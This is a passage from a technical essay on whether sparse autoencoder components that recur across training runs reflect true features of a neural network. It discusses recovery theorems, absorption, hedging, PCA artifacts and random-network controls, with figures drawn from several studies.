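The theorem requires every combination of K factors to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The coloured shapes in the previous section don't meet this requirement. Nine combined components, with one active at a time, could represent the same activations as six separate components with two active at a time. This was possible because colour and shape always had equal strength and no two colours appeared together. If blue had a strength of 1 and square a strength of 2, the activation would no longer lie along the "blue square" direction. Many real concepts also exclude one another, so a real layer is unlikely to meet the requirement in full.

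### Which concepts a small dictionary finds

A real dictionary may have far fewer components than the network has concepts, and it reconstructs the activations only roughly. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of factor i, the share of inputs on which it is active. Rank the factors from most to least prevalent, and let T(m) be the total prevalence of all the factors after the first m. A dictionary with m components will contain a close match for factor i whenever

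pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on how close the match must be but not on m or M. The dictionary must have the right number of active components and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Each factor must also sometimes appear without each of the others.

The reasoning resembles the argument about planes. If the factors beyond the first m are rare enough, a dictionary with a low loss has to reconstruct combinations of the common factors well. It must then span nearly the same planes as those factors and have nearly the same directions where the planes meet.

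In this example, pᵢ = 0.6/i², so the most common concept is active on 60 percent of inputs and the tenth most common on 0.6 percent. The value of C is unknown, so the example assumes C = 4.

| Dictionary size m | T(m) | Required prevalence, 4 × T(m) | Concepts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60% | 2.4% | 1 to 5 |
| 400 | 0.15% | 0.60% | 1 to 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.024% | 1 to 50 |

The concepts that pass at one dictionary size also pass at every larger size, so they should persist as the dictionary grows. But their share of the dictionary shrinks from 5 percent at the smallest size to 0.5 percent at the largest. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the guarantee is probably far too cautious.

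The result also depends on how quickly prevalence falls. If pᵢ is instead proportional to 1/i, rare concepts make up much more of the total. With C = 4, the dictionary then needs about 78 percent as many components as there are concepts before even the most common concept passes. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this slower decline, and Song and colleagues used it in one of their simulations of language data. If concepts follow it too, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about them.

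### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so each text gives a single activation. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 components on about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many components in a small dictionary persist in all larger ones. In the 4,096-component dictionary, 72.6 percent of components for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a one-to-one match in each of the five larger dictionaries, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Comparing activity on the same texts instead of direction gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent.

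In the 32,768-component dictionary, only 48.5 percent of Gemini's components persisted. But only 54.5 percent matched when the researchers changed the seed but not the size, so most of the loss can't be due to size. The number of active components also matters. In the main experiment, that number rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the 4,096-component dictionary 128 active components from the start, persistence fell to 58.7 percent for Gemini and 63.6 percent for Nemotron.

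The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share the components that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues compared five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE components had a match in the dictionary from another collection. For comparison, they computed each collection's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 percent of these had a match, and usually only about 1 percent did.

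That is good evidence against the idea that any method would find the same directions in similar data. But principal components are easy to beat, since small changes in the data can rotate directions with similar variance. Eight of the ten pairs of collections also had texts in common, which may account for some of the higher figures.

The theory's third prediction is that a large enough dictionary should contain both broad concepts and their subtypes. Earlier work had found that a broad component in a small dictionary splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and the split seemed permanent. Peng and colleagues looked for single components that identified the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, every level of all three hierarchies was easiest to identify in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 components.

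Some broad concepts disappeared and then returned. The table shows the share of words in each group that activated the Gemini component for words beginning with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 components, separate components for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary had both these narrower components and the general one. Someone who compared only the two smaller dictionaries might have concluded that the general "a" component was an artifact.

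The disappearance depended on the limit on active components as well as on dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active components, the dip went away. Under a tight limit, representing "begins with a" and "begins with ab" with one component instead of two leaves room for another component. A broad component can therefore fail to recur because the researcher set the limit too low.

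Matching components across runs is also harder if a narrow concept is active only when a broad one is. An SAE can then add some of the narrow concept's strength to the broad component and compensate by subtracting the broad direction from the narrow component. The reconstruction and the inputs on which each component is active stay the same. If the two directions are at right angles and one run subtracts twice the broad direction while another subtracts none, the cosine between the two runs' narrow components is only 0.45. Comparing directions would reject this match, but comparing when the components are active could still find it.

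### Why rare concepts fail to recur

The recovery principle covers only the most prevalent concepts. In the example with pᵢ = 0.6/i², suppose all concepts have the same strength and are at right angles, so that leaving one out raises the average error in proportion to its prevalence. Omitting the most common concept then raises the error 10,000 times as much as omitting the hundredth. In a dictionary of 100 components, swapping the hundredth concept for the 101st changes the error by only about one part in 5,000. Both concepts are real, but which one the dictionary includes could easily depend on the random seed.

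The earlier argument about artifacts used q for the probability that a run finds a given true factor. From these numbers, q appears to be close to 1 for common concepts and to fall steeply near the limit of the dictionary's capacity. Failure to recur would then be strong evidence against a component active on 5 percent of inputs, but weak evidence against one active on one input in a million.

Song and colleagues measured how SAEs divide their capacity. They made synthetic data from ten groups of 80 factors, with the groups' frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and trained SAEs with only 80 components. The number of components that went to group i was roughly

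Dᵢ = 80 · pᵢ^1.4 / Σⱼ pⱼ^1.4

where pᵢ is the group's frequency. By this formula, the most common group receives about 38 components and the rarest receives one or two. The most common group is ten times as frequent but gets 25 times as many components. In a larger dictionary, common groups could have components to spare while rare groups still had too few.

They found a similar pattern in real activations. The table shows how closely components matched between separate TopK runs on Pythia-160M.

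| Times active per million tokens | Components | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The table shows no sign that spare capacity harms the most common components. But its extremes contain only 160 components in total. About 83 percent of the components are in the third and fourth rows, where the averages differ by 0.05 and the standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.16. Frequency is therefore a weak predictor of whether a typical component will recur.

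### Predicting recurrence from one run

The weak relationship in the middle of the table helps explain why frequency alone predicted stability poorly for Lim and colleagues. Ranking by frequency placed stable components above unstable ones only 61 percent of the time, and on GPT-2 it did no better than guessing. Adding frequency to the other five statistics they used did not improve the prediction.

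Lim and colleagues excluded components that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million) so that the prediction couldn't succeed just by spotting dead components. The same cutoff would remove the first two rows of Song and colleagues' table, which have the lowest similarity. The two studies used different networks, but their results are compatible if rarity matters mostly for very rare components.

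Peng and colleagues found a much stronger relationship. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 components, ranking components by prevalence placed a persistent one above a non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. For matches between different collections of texts, ranking each component by its prevalence in the collection where it was rarer gave the right order 84 to 93 percent of the time.

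Their definition of prevalence probably explains part of the difference. They counted a component as active only when its strength exceeded the median of all positive strengths in that SAE, so a component's measured prevalence rises with its strength as well as its frequency. In Lim and colleagues' data, average strength alone gave the right order 78 percent of the time, and the increase in error after removing the component gave it 80 percent of the time.

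A concept's strength should affect whether an SAE finds it, because the SAE is trained to reduce squared error. A concept that is active on 1 percent of inputs with a strength of 1 adds 0.01 to the average error if the SAE leaves it out. One that is active on 0.1 percent of inputs with a strength of 10 adds 0.1. The second concept is rarer, but learning it removes ten times as much error. The recovery principle can rank concepts by frequency alone because it assumes they all have similar ranges of strength.

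Lim and colleagues' best single predictor of recurrence was how close a component is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Components in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because every run should have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for rotation. The result may only reflect that it is easier to find some direction above the threshold in a crowded region. But matched components in the most crowded tenth responded more similarly to the same text than those in the most isolated tenth, with median correlations of 0.95 and 0.87. Crowded regions may instead hold important concepts that draw many components in every run.

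The prediction also carries over to other networks. Trained on Pythia-70M, it gave the right order 82 percent of the time on Pythia-410M, nearly as often as a prediction trained on that network. On GPT-2 it reached 77 percent, after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for the new network. Someone with a single run could therefore get a rough idea of which components would recur without doing more runs. But the test was somewhat easier than predicting recurrence for every component, because it left out those that matched in only one of the other two runs.

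*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes another predictor, the alignment score, which is the dot product of a component's encoder row and its decoder direction. In standard SAEs, many components score near 1 and a substantial group scores near 0. The score had a correlation of 0.65 with a component's highest cosine similarity to any component in another dictionary.

### Instability that training causes

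If training were perfect, limited capacity would be the only reason to miss a true factor that meets the theorems' conditions. Several experiments show that training also causes disagreement between runs.

One source is the encoder, which has to estimate the strengths in a single step. Choi and colleagues tested a ReLU SAE whose 3,072 directions nearly matched the true ones (average cosine 0.98). It explained 66 percent of the variance with the encoder's strengths, and 89 percent when they kept the directions but searched for better strengths for each activation. Nelson and colleagues saw the same problem between runs. On synthetic data with random directions, two AbsTopK dictionaries were very similar, but the sets of components active on the same input overlapped by only 49 percent. The overlap was 91 percent when the strengths came from a search algorithm instead.

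Errors in the strengths can also damage the directions, because training uses the strengths to adjust each direction. ConSDL avoids this by searching for the strengths before every update. The search uses a penalty that makes the strengths too small, so ConSDL then recalculates them without the penalty. On Pythia-160M, this recalculation raised the average cosine between matched components of different runs from 0.29 to 0.84. Most of the dictionary was dead without it.

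In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the SAEs recovered fewer of the true directions as some directions became much more common than others, while ConSDL still recovered nearly all of them. The rare directions were therefore recoverable, and the SAEs missed them because of how the SAEs were trained.

On real activations, the encoder explains less. ConSDL's average cosine between runs was only 1.9 percent higher than that of the best of six SAE types, though its agreement of strengths was 13.3 percent higher than the best. Nelson and colleagues' search algorithm didn't help on Pythia-160M. For TopK dictionaries, the overlap between active sets was 35 percent with the search and 40 percent with the SAE's own encoder.

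TopK dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near opposite, because strengths can't be negative. Allowing negative strengths, as AbsTopK does, is a simpler change and helped more, raising the overlap on Pythia-160M from 40 to 63 percent. Reconstruction became slightly worse, so the higher agreement didn't come from a better solution.

#### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung's method does improve both. It sets every alignment score to 1 by adding the right multiple of the decoder direction to each encoder row. In the example from the first section, the diagonal component had the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder row (1, 1), which gives a score of 1.4. Subtracting 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the encoder row to (0.76, 0.68), which gives a score of exactly 1. For the activation (3, 4), the new row gives 2.28 + 2.72 = 5, the correct strength. The original row gave 7 and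 needed a bias of −2.

With this constraint, almost none of the 4,096 components in ReLU SAEs were dead, compared with about 20 percent in standard training, and reconstruction improved at equal sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries from different runs were also more similar throughout training.

We would expect both higher agreement and lower error if standard runs were stuck in poor solutions. The four SAE types that Nelson and colleagues compared on real activations had shown the opposite pattern, so aligned training is the better evidence that imperfect training causes some of the disagreement on real networks, though it doesn't show how much. Fewer dead components would raise the average similarity even if the working components agreed no better. The main experiments also used only 50 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that recurrence is still rising at that point, so the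 constraint may partly work by helping runs reach the same solutions sooner.

### What persistence says about true factors

The uniqueness theorems assume that each activation is a sum of a few true factors. If that is correct, concepts should persist across training runs, so persistence is evidence for the assumption. The strength of that evidence depends on whether concepts would also persist if there were no true factors.

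On a uniform circle, which has no preferred directions, a small dictionary's directions can still persist in a larger one. Suppose the small dictionary has eight evenly spaced directions and the larger one has 24. Each of the eight is then within 7.5 degrees of one of the 24, with a cosine of at least 0.99, so all eight would persist.

Peng and colleagues guarded against this with a stricter test, which counted a match only if neither component had any other partner above the threshold. On the circle, each of the eight directions would have at least six partners, so none would count. In their comparison of different collections of texts, the stricter rule barely changed the result, from 26–59 percent to 25–57 percent. Smooth curves covered by many similar components therefore can't explain most of those matches. The test doesn't rule out every alternative, because a component that stands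 for two concepts that often occur together could also have a single clear partner in every dictionary.

The theory is also hard to refute with these tests. Because the constant C is unknown, the theory predicts that many components will persist but not how many, so 40 percent would fit it as well as 70 percent. It would be a more serious problem for the theory if very common components failed to persist in dictionaries with enough active components. So far, the most common components have persisted most often.

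Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks what the loss alone requires of the best dictionary, without assuming true factors. For the loss with a penalty on total strength, Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. Sparse, independent concepts meet them whatever their directions, but a component that is active only when another one is active does not. Switching to a combined component on those inputs lowers the penalty, so the broad component stops being active there. An SAE with this loss will therefore tend to split broad concepts, whether or not the network stores them as broad concepts.

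Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary grows without limit, its components become narrower until each direction found in the data has its own component. In Peng and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a growing dictionary keeps its broad components and adds rarer ones. Their measurements fit this theory, since larger SAEs had about as many common components as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. The groups produced by an ordinary clustering method instead all shrank as their number grew.

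But the two theories describe different methods. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which cap the number of active components, while Dorrell analysed a penalty on their total strength. Dorrell's limit also requires an impractically large dictionary, whose size is roughly half the square of the number of activations. Repeating the persistence tests with ReLU SAEs would show whether broad components persist because the network has them or because a fixed cap on active components favours them. The tests are also worth repeating on the internal layers of language models, since Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts.

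## How a component can recur in every run and still be spurious

Claim two, that a component is real if it keeps recurring, has a simple counterexample in principal component analysis (PCA), a common method for finding directions in data.

Suppose two factors generated a set of activations: how formal a text is and how long its sentences are. The factors lie on perpendicular axes. Their strengths each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6, because formal texts tend to have longer sentences. PCA first returns the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. At an angle θ from the formality axis, the variance is

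cos² θ + sin² θ + 2 × 0.6 × cos θ sin θ = 1 + 0.6 sin 2θ

The variance is largest at 45°, where it is 1.6, and smallest at −45°, where it is 0.4. PCA therefore returns the sum and difference of the two factors, neither of which is a true factor. But each has a cosine of 0.707 with a true axis, so at the usual threshold of 0.7, even a researcher who could compare them with the ground truth would count both factors as found.

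These wrong directions recur almost perfectly. With 10,000 texts, the typical error in the angle is about 0.4°, so two independent samples give directions with a cosine above 0.999, and more data would bring them closer. Given enough texts, PCA would find the same sum and difference even if the correlation were 0.05. The directions would change from sample to sample only if the correlation were exactly zero, because the variance would then be the same in every direction. The correlation between the factors therefore makes PCA's answer both reproducible and wrong here.

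PCA uses only variances and correlations. An SAE also uses sparsity, so it can often separate correlated factors. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on two correlated factors, and the SAEs recovered both when they had a component for each. But sometimes the loss is lower for a mixture than for the true factors, and training then pulls every run towards the mixture.

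### Mixtures that lower the loss

This can happen when a narrow concept is active only when a broad one is. In the main example from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), the broad concept is that a word starts with S, and the narrow one is the word "short". An SAE with one component for each concept must activate both on the word "short". As with the blue square earlier, one combined component has a lower total strength than two separate ones. The "short" component can therefore point along the sum of the two directions while the "starts with S" component stays off on that word, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The narrow component has absorbed part of the broad concept, and Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss.

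They also saw this happen when they trained an SAE on synthetic data with four perpendicular factors, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the factors were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare factor could appear only with the common one, the SAE's component for the common factor switched off whenever the rare factor appeared, and the component for the rare factor pointed along the sum of both.

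Both components would pass a recurrence test. The one for the common factor has exactly the right decoder direction, so it would match across runs and match the ground truth, despite the gap in its activity. Comparing activity between runs wouldn't reveal the gap if every run had the same one. The component for the rare factor lies at 45° to that factor, so its cosine with the factor is 0.707, the same as for PCA's sum.

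In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a component identifies words that start with S fairly well but stays off for "short", where a component for that word is active instead. The "short" component's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a classifier for the initial S, about a fifth of the main component's. But it is about five times as strong on that word, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting it disrupted the model's answer about the first letter far more than deleting any other component. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part along the classifier's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

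It would be worth checking whether separate runs leave out the same words. If the omissions differ, comparing the activity of matched components would reveal them. If they are the same, "starts with S" would look like a stable concept even though it is wrong about "short" in every run.

#### Too few components

An SAE without enough components to go round also has a reason to mix concepts, this time to reduce the squared error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging. Their simplest case has a single component and two perpendicular concepts, a narrow one that appears only with a broad one. Let p be the share of inputs with the broad concept alone and q the share with both. If we ignore the constant c, the error is lowest when the component points at an angle θ from the broad concept, where

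tan 2θ = 2q / p

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the angle is about 17°, and the component has a cosine of 0.96 with the broad concept and 0.29 with the narrow one. That is close enough to the broad concept for most purposes. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the angle is about 40° and the cosines are 0.76 and 0.65. This component is nearly an even blend of the two concepts, but it would still match the broad one at a threshold of 0.7.

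Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found a single minimum, which lay between the two concepts. The sparsity penalty did not move it. With only one minimum, the starting point of training makes no difference. When two concepts appeared together less often than chance would predict, the component instead included a negative amount of the second.

To look for hedging in real networks, they added 64 new components to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old components were mixtures, they should lose some of the directions that the new ones take over. On Gemma-2-2B, this happened at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 components or fewer. Adding components can therefore reveal a mixture that would recur in any number of reruns at a fixed size.

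#### Too few active components

The limit on active components can have the same effect, even when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five factors, each active 40 percent of the time, so that two were active on average. The fifth factor was correlated with the other four. An SAE allowed two active components on average recovered all five factors. They then lowered the limit to 1.8 and started the SAE at the true directions. Training moved it away from them, and the components for the other four factors each took on some of the fifth.

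A larger test had 50 factors, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents reached an error of 2.73, while the true directions under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active factors, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it regardless of the starting weights.

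This complicates the recurrence test, because Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues both found that the components of TopK SAEs recur more when fewer may be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs in common use already allow too few. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with correlated factors, and all four recovered the factors better with 100 active components than with 20. For TopK, the average cosine between a true factor and its closest component rose from 0.64 to 0.83. These results are a good reason not to choose the limit by recurrence alone, though they come from separate experiments on different data and so don't show that the most reproducible setting is also the most mixed.

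Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs only one training run. If many components contain some of the same concept, they will resemble each other, so the average absolute cosine between the components of one dictionary should rise. On their synthetic data, this average was lowest when the limit on active components matched the true number of active factors. On Gemma-2-2B, single components identified known concepts best at the limit indicated by this average.

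### Shapes that come from the mathematics

Sometimes the method determines the shape of the result almost regardless of what the data are about. Imagine four weather stations spaced equally around a round lake. Temperatures at neighbouring stations have a correlation of 0.5, and those at opposite stations 0.2. Pollen counts vary more locally, with correlations of 0.3 and 0.1. PCA returns the same four patterns for both:

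| Pattern around the lake | Variance, temperature | Variance, pollen |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The first pattern is an overall level and the others are waves. All of these patterns would be the same for any quantity whose correlations depend only on the distance between stations. Only the variances carry information about temperature or pollen. The second and third patterns have equal variance, so PCA can return any rotation of them, which shifts the wave around the lake. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a general version of this result for physical systems on a regular grid that look the same from every point. The principal components of such systems correspond to the waves that fit the grid.

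Geneticists have met this problem in maps of human populations. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies from many places, plotted each component on a map, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting Principal Component Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation*, showed that similar waves appear in simulated populations with no such migrations. The waves can arise just because people tend to have children with others who live nearby, which makes neighbouring populations genetically similar. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built a version of PCA that models this local similarity, so that waves caused by it don't obscure the signs of specific migrations.

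Recordings that change smoothly over time have the same effect. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that PCA finds oscillations in smooth signals, and in shifted copies of one signal, even when nothing in them oscillates. A neuroscientist could record from new animals and get the same oscillations each time. Dyer and Kording note that more flexible methods have similar problems. For example, a variant of PCA designed to find rotating patterns in brain activity can find them where there are none.

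A wave among the components may still reflect a real cycle, such as the rise and fall of daily temperatures. But smoothness alone can produce the same component, and it would recur in either case, so repeating the analysis can't show which one caused it. Running PCA on artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no cycle could help settle the question.

An SAE doesn't compute principal components, but it can also produce artifacts that recur across runs. The clusters of rare components in the replication of Anthropic's work were probably such artifacts.

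### A result built into the data

Even a method with no such bias can return the same spurious result every time if every repetition uses the same selection of data. Critics of the "Big Five" personality traits have argued that this happened in psychology.

In 1936, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed about 18,000 English words that can describe people. Raymond Cattell later condensed the roughly 4,500 that name stable traits into 35 rating scales, partly by his own judgement. *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings* (Tupes and Christal, 1961) applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for a few underlying factors behind many correlated measurements, to ratings of eight groups, from airmen to graduate students. The rating scales were drawn largely from Cattell's. The same five factors appeared in group after group: surgency (roughly, extraversion),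 agreeableness, dependability, emotional stability and culture.

Block (1995), in *A Contrarian View of the Five-Factor Approach to Personality Description*, objected that the choice of scales may have predetermined the result. If a list has six scales for sociability and none for honesty, factor analysis can find a sociability factor in every group but no honesty factor, however many people are tested.

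In *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?*, Passini and Norman (1966) asked students to rate classmates they had only just met, and found much the same five factors. The raters knew almost nothing about how these classmates behaved, so the factors probably reflected, at least partly, the raters' own ideas about which traits go together.

The best reply to Block came from studies that changed the list. Saucier and Goldberg (1996), in *Evidence for the Big Five in Analyses of Familiar English Personality Adjectives*, used 435 adjectives chosen for their familiarity and found factors close to the original five. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, compared studies based on the vocabularies of seven languages and found six recurring factors, including one for honesty and humility. Much of the original structure therefore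 reappeared with different words, but the number of factors was not always five in other languages. Agreement among the eight groups of 1961 could not have settled either point.

SAE runs that share a text collection can all return the same spurious component. If legal documents in the collection nearly always mention courts and dates together, every run may return one component for the pair, because changing the random seed doesn't add documents that mention only one of them.

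### What stability shows in clustering

A theorem about clustering, the task of dividing data points into groups, explains what these cases have in common. Users of clustering methods often have to choose the number of groups, and a popular rule is to pick the number for which different random samples give the most similar groupings. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, analysed this rule for methods that minimise an objective function. If the function has a single best solution for the population as a whole, groupings from different samples agree more and more closely as the samples grow. If symmetry gives it several equally good solutions, the groupings keep disagreeing, and neither result depends on whether the groups are the right ones.

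For example, suppose the data consist of three tight, equally large clumps on a line, and a researcher asks for two groups. The method chooses the grouping with the smallest average squared distance from each point to the centre of its group. If the clumps are at 0, 4 and 10, this average is 2.7 when the first two are merged and 6 when the last two are merged, so the method merges the first two in every large sample. If the clumps are at 0, 5 and 10, the average is 4.2 for either merger, and the result depends on chance variation in the sample. Two groups is the wrong answer in both cases because there are three clumps. The wrong answer is stable in the first case only because the spacing is uneven.

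The theorem concerns new samples and assumes that the method finds the best solution. SAE reruns usually keep the same data and change the starting weights, so agreement between them shows that training tends to reach the same minimum of the loss. It doesn't show that this minimum is the true dictionary, which claim two needs as a separate premise.

The uniqueness theorems in the previous section give conditions under which the premise holds, and each of the SAE mixtures above violates one of them. Absorption occurs when a narrow concept never appears without a broad one, and hedging occurs when the dictionary is too small. The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found occurs when too few components are allowed to be active. In all three cases, one solution can clearly have the lowest loss and still be wrong.

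More runs can't distinguish true factors from spurious components that recur just as reliably. Suppose that 50 percent of a dictionary's components are true factors, 20 percent are stable mixtures and 30 percent are artifacts of the run. True factors and mixtures each have a 90 percent chance of matching in another run, and artifacts have a 10 percent chance. Among the components that match in one other run, 68 percent are true factors, up from 50. Among those that match in many runs, the share approaches a limit of 71 percent (50 out of 70), because more runs filter out the artifacts but not the mixtures.

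### Random networks as a control

Researchers lack ground truth for a real network, but they can run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. If a test gives the same result there, it isn't measuring what the network learned. Heap and colleagues did this for automatic descriptions, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained model's weights. Descriptions scored clearly worse for the smallest random networks than for their trained counterparts, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In another control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, and scores fell close to chance.

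The difference between these controls suggests where the readable components came from. Suppose the numbers that enter a network for a piece of text have the form x = D z, where most of the strengths in z are zero. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W produces

W x = (W D) z

The new directions have the same strengths as the old ones, so the output is as sparse as the input. A random network can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues found support for this in small simulations. They also found signs that random layers can make data sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

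The components of random networks differed in kind from those of trained networks. They tended to respond to one token or a few, and unlike the components of trained networks, they didn't become more abstract in later layers. They would be spurious as evidence of what a network had learned, even though they weren't artifacts of the run.

Recurrence collapsed on the random copy of GPT-2. This counts in favour of recurrence as a test, because components that reflect structure in the text might have been expected to recur even there.

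Recurrence may have collapsed because the dictionaries had too few components, even though the activations still had plenty of structure. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, and the dictionaries had 16,384 components. If the random network mostly passed on which token it had received, no dictionary had room for all of them, and each run may have kept a different selection. Training a much larger dictionary on the random network would test this.

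Comparison with a random network also fails to catch mixtures of learned concepts. An SAE might merge a trained network's separate directions for courts and dates into one component. The random network has neither concept, so the merged component should not appear there. It would pass the control and recur in every run.

### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder rows were fixed at random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. The concept score is the accuracy of the best single component at recognising a known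 concept. The editing score measures whether changing components can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE version | Explained variance | Concept score | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

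Descriptions of the components were also nearly as accurate for the version with nearly fixed directions (0.88) as for the trained SAE (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, though the scores are close partly because the comparison uses the best random version for each one. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

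Recurrence would detect these random dictionaries, which the other scores barely do. The SAEs had 73,728 components in 2,304 dimensions, so by the chance formula, a fixed random direction would have a best match of only about 0.10 in a second run with a different random start. Directions that can move a little would match better, but still well below 0.7. If two components with unrelated starting directions both move as far as they can towards the same concept, each ends with a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, and their cosine with each other is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

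Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs may achieve much of their reconstruction by making small adjustments to random directions. They found that after 5 percent of training, most directions in a JumpReLU SAE were still close to where they had started, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end. If most directions stayed that close to their starting points until the end, dictionaries from different seeds would hardly match. Yet about 60 percent of the JumpReLU components that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 were stable, so training must have moved those components to directions that depend on the data, at least in that network.

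#### Recovery when the truth is known

A component can depend on the data and still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tested correctness on synthetic data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of components and of active components. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems likely in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three types only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

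The contrast was starker when all factors were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three types recovered almost none, even though they still explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 factors had a component with a cosine above 0.8. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves fewer alternatives during training. On Gemma-2-2B, however, random versions came about as close to the trained SAE for TopK as for the other types.

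These failed dictionaries would make a good test of claim two, but Korznikov and colleagues don't report how well they matched between runs. Recurrence would have detected the failure that explained variance missed if each run returned different wrong directions, but not if the runs agreed on the same ones. In the data with unequal frequencies, the result may well favour recurrence, because the factors the SAEs recovered were the common ones, and common components also recur most in real networks.

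#### Whether recurring components are more useful

On real networks, claim two also makes a prediction about usefulness. If recurring components are more often real, a dictionary made from them should do better when people put it to use. Gerasimov and colleagues compared their dictionary of the most frequently recurring components with a standard TopK SAE on GPT-2:

| Test | Standard SAE | Most recurring components |
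|---|---|---|
| Recognising a concept with one component | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one classifier without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

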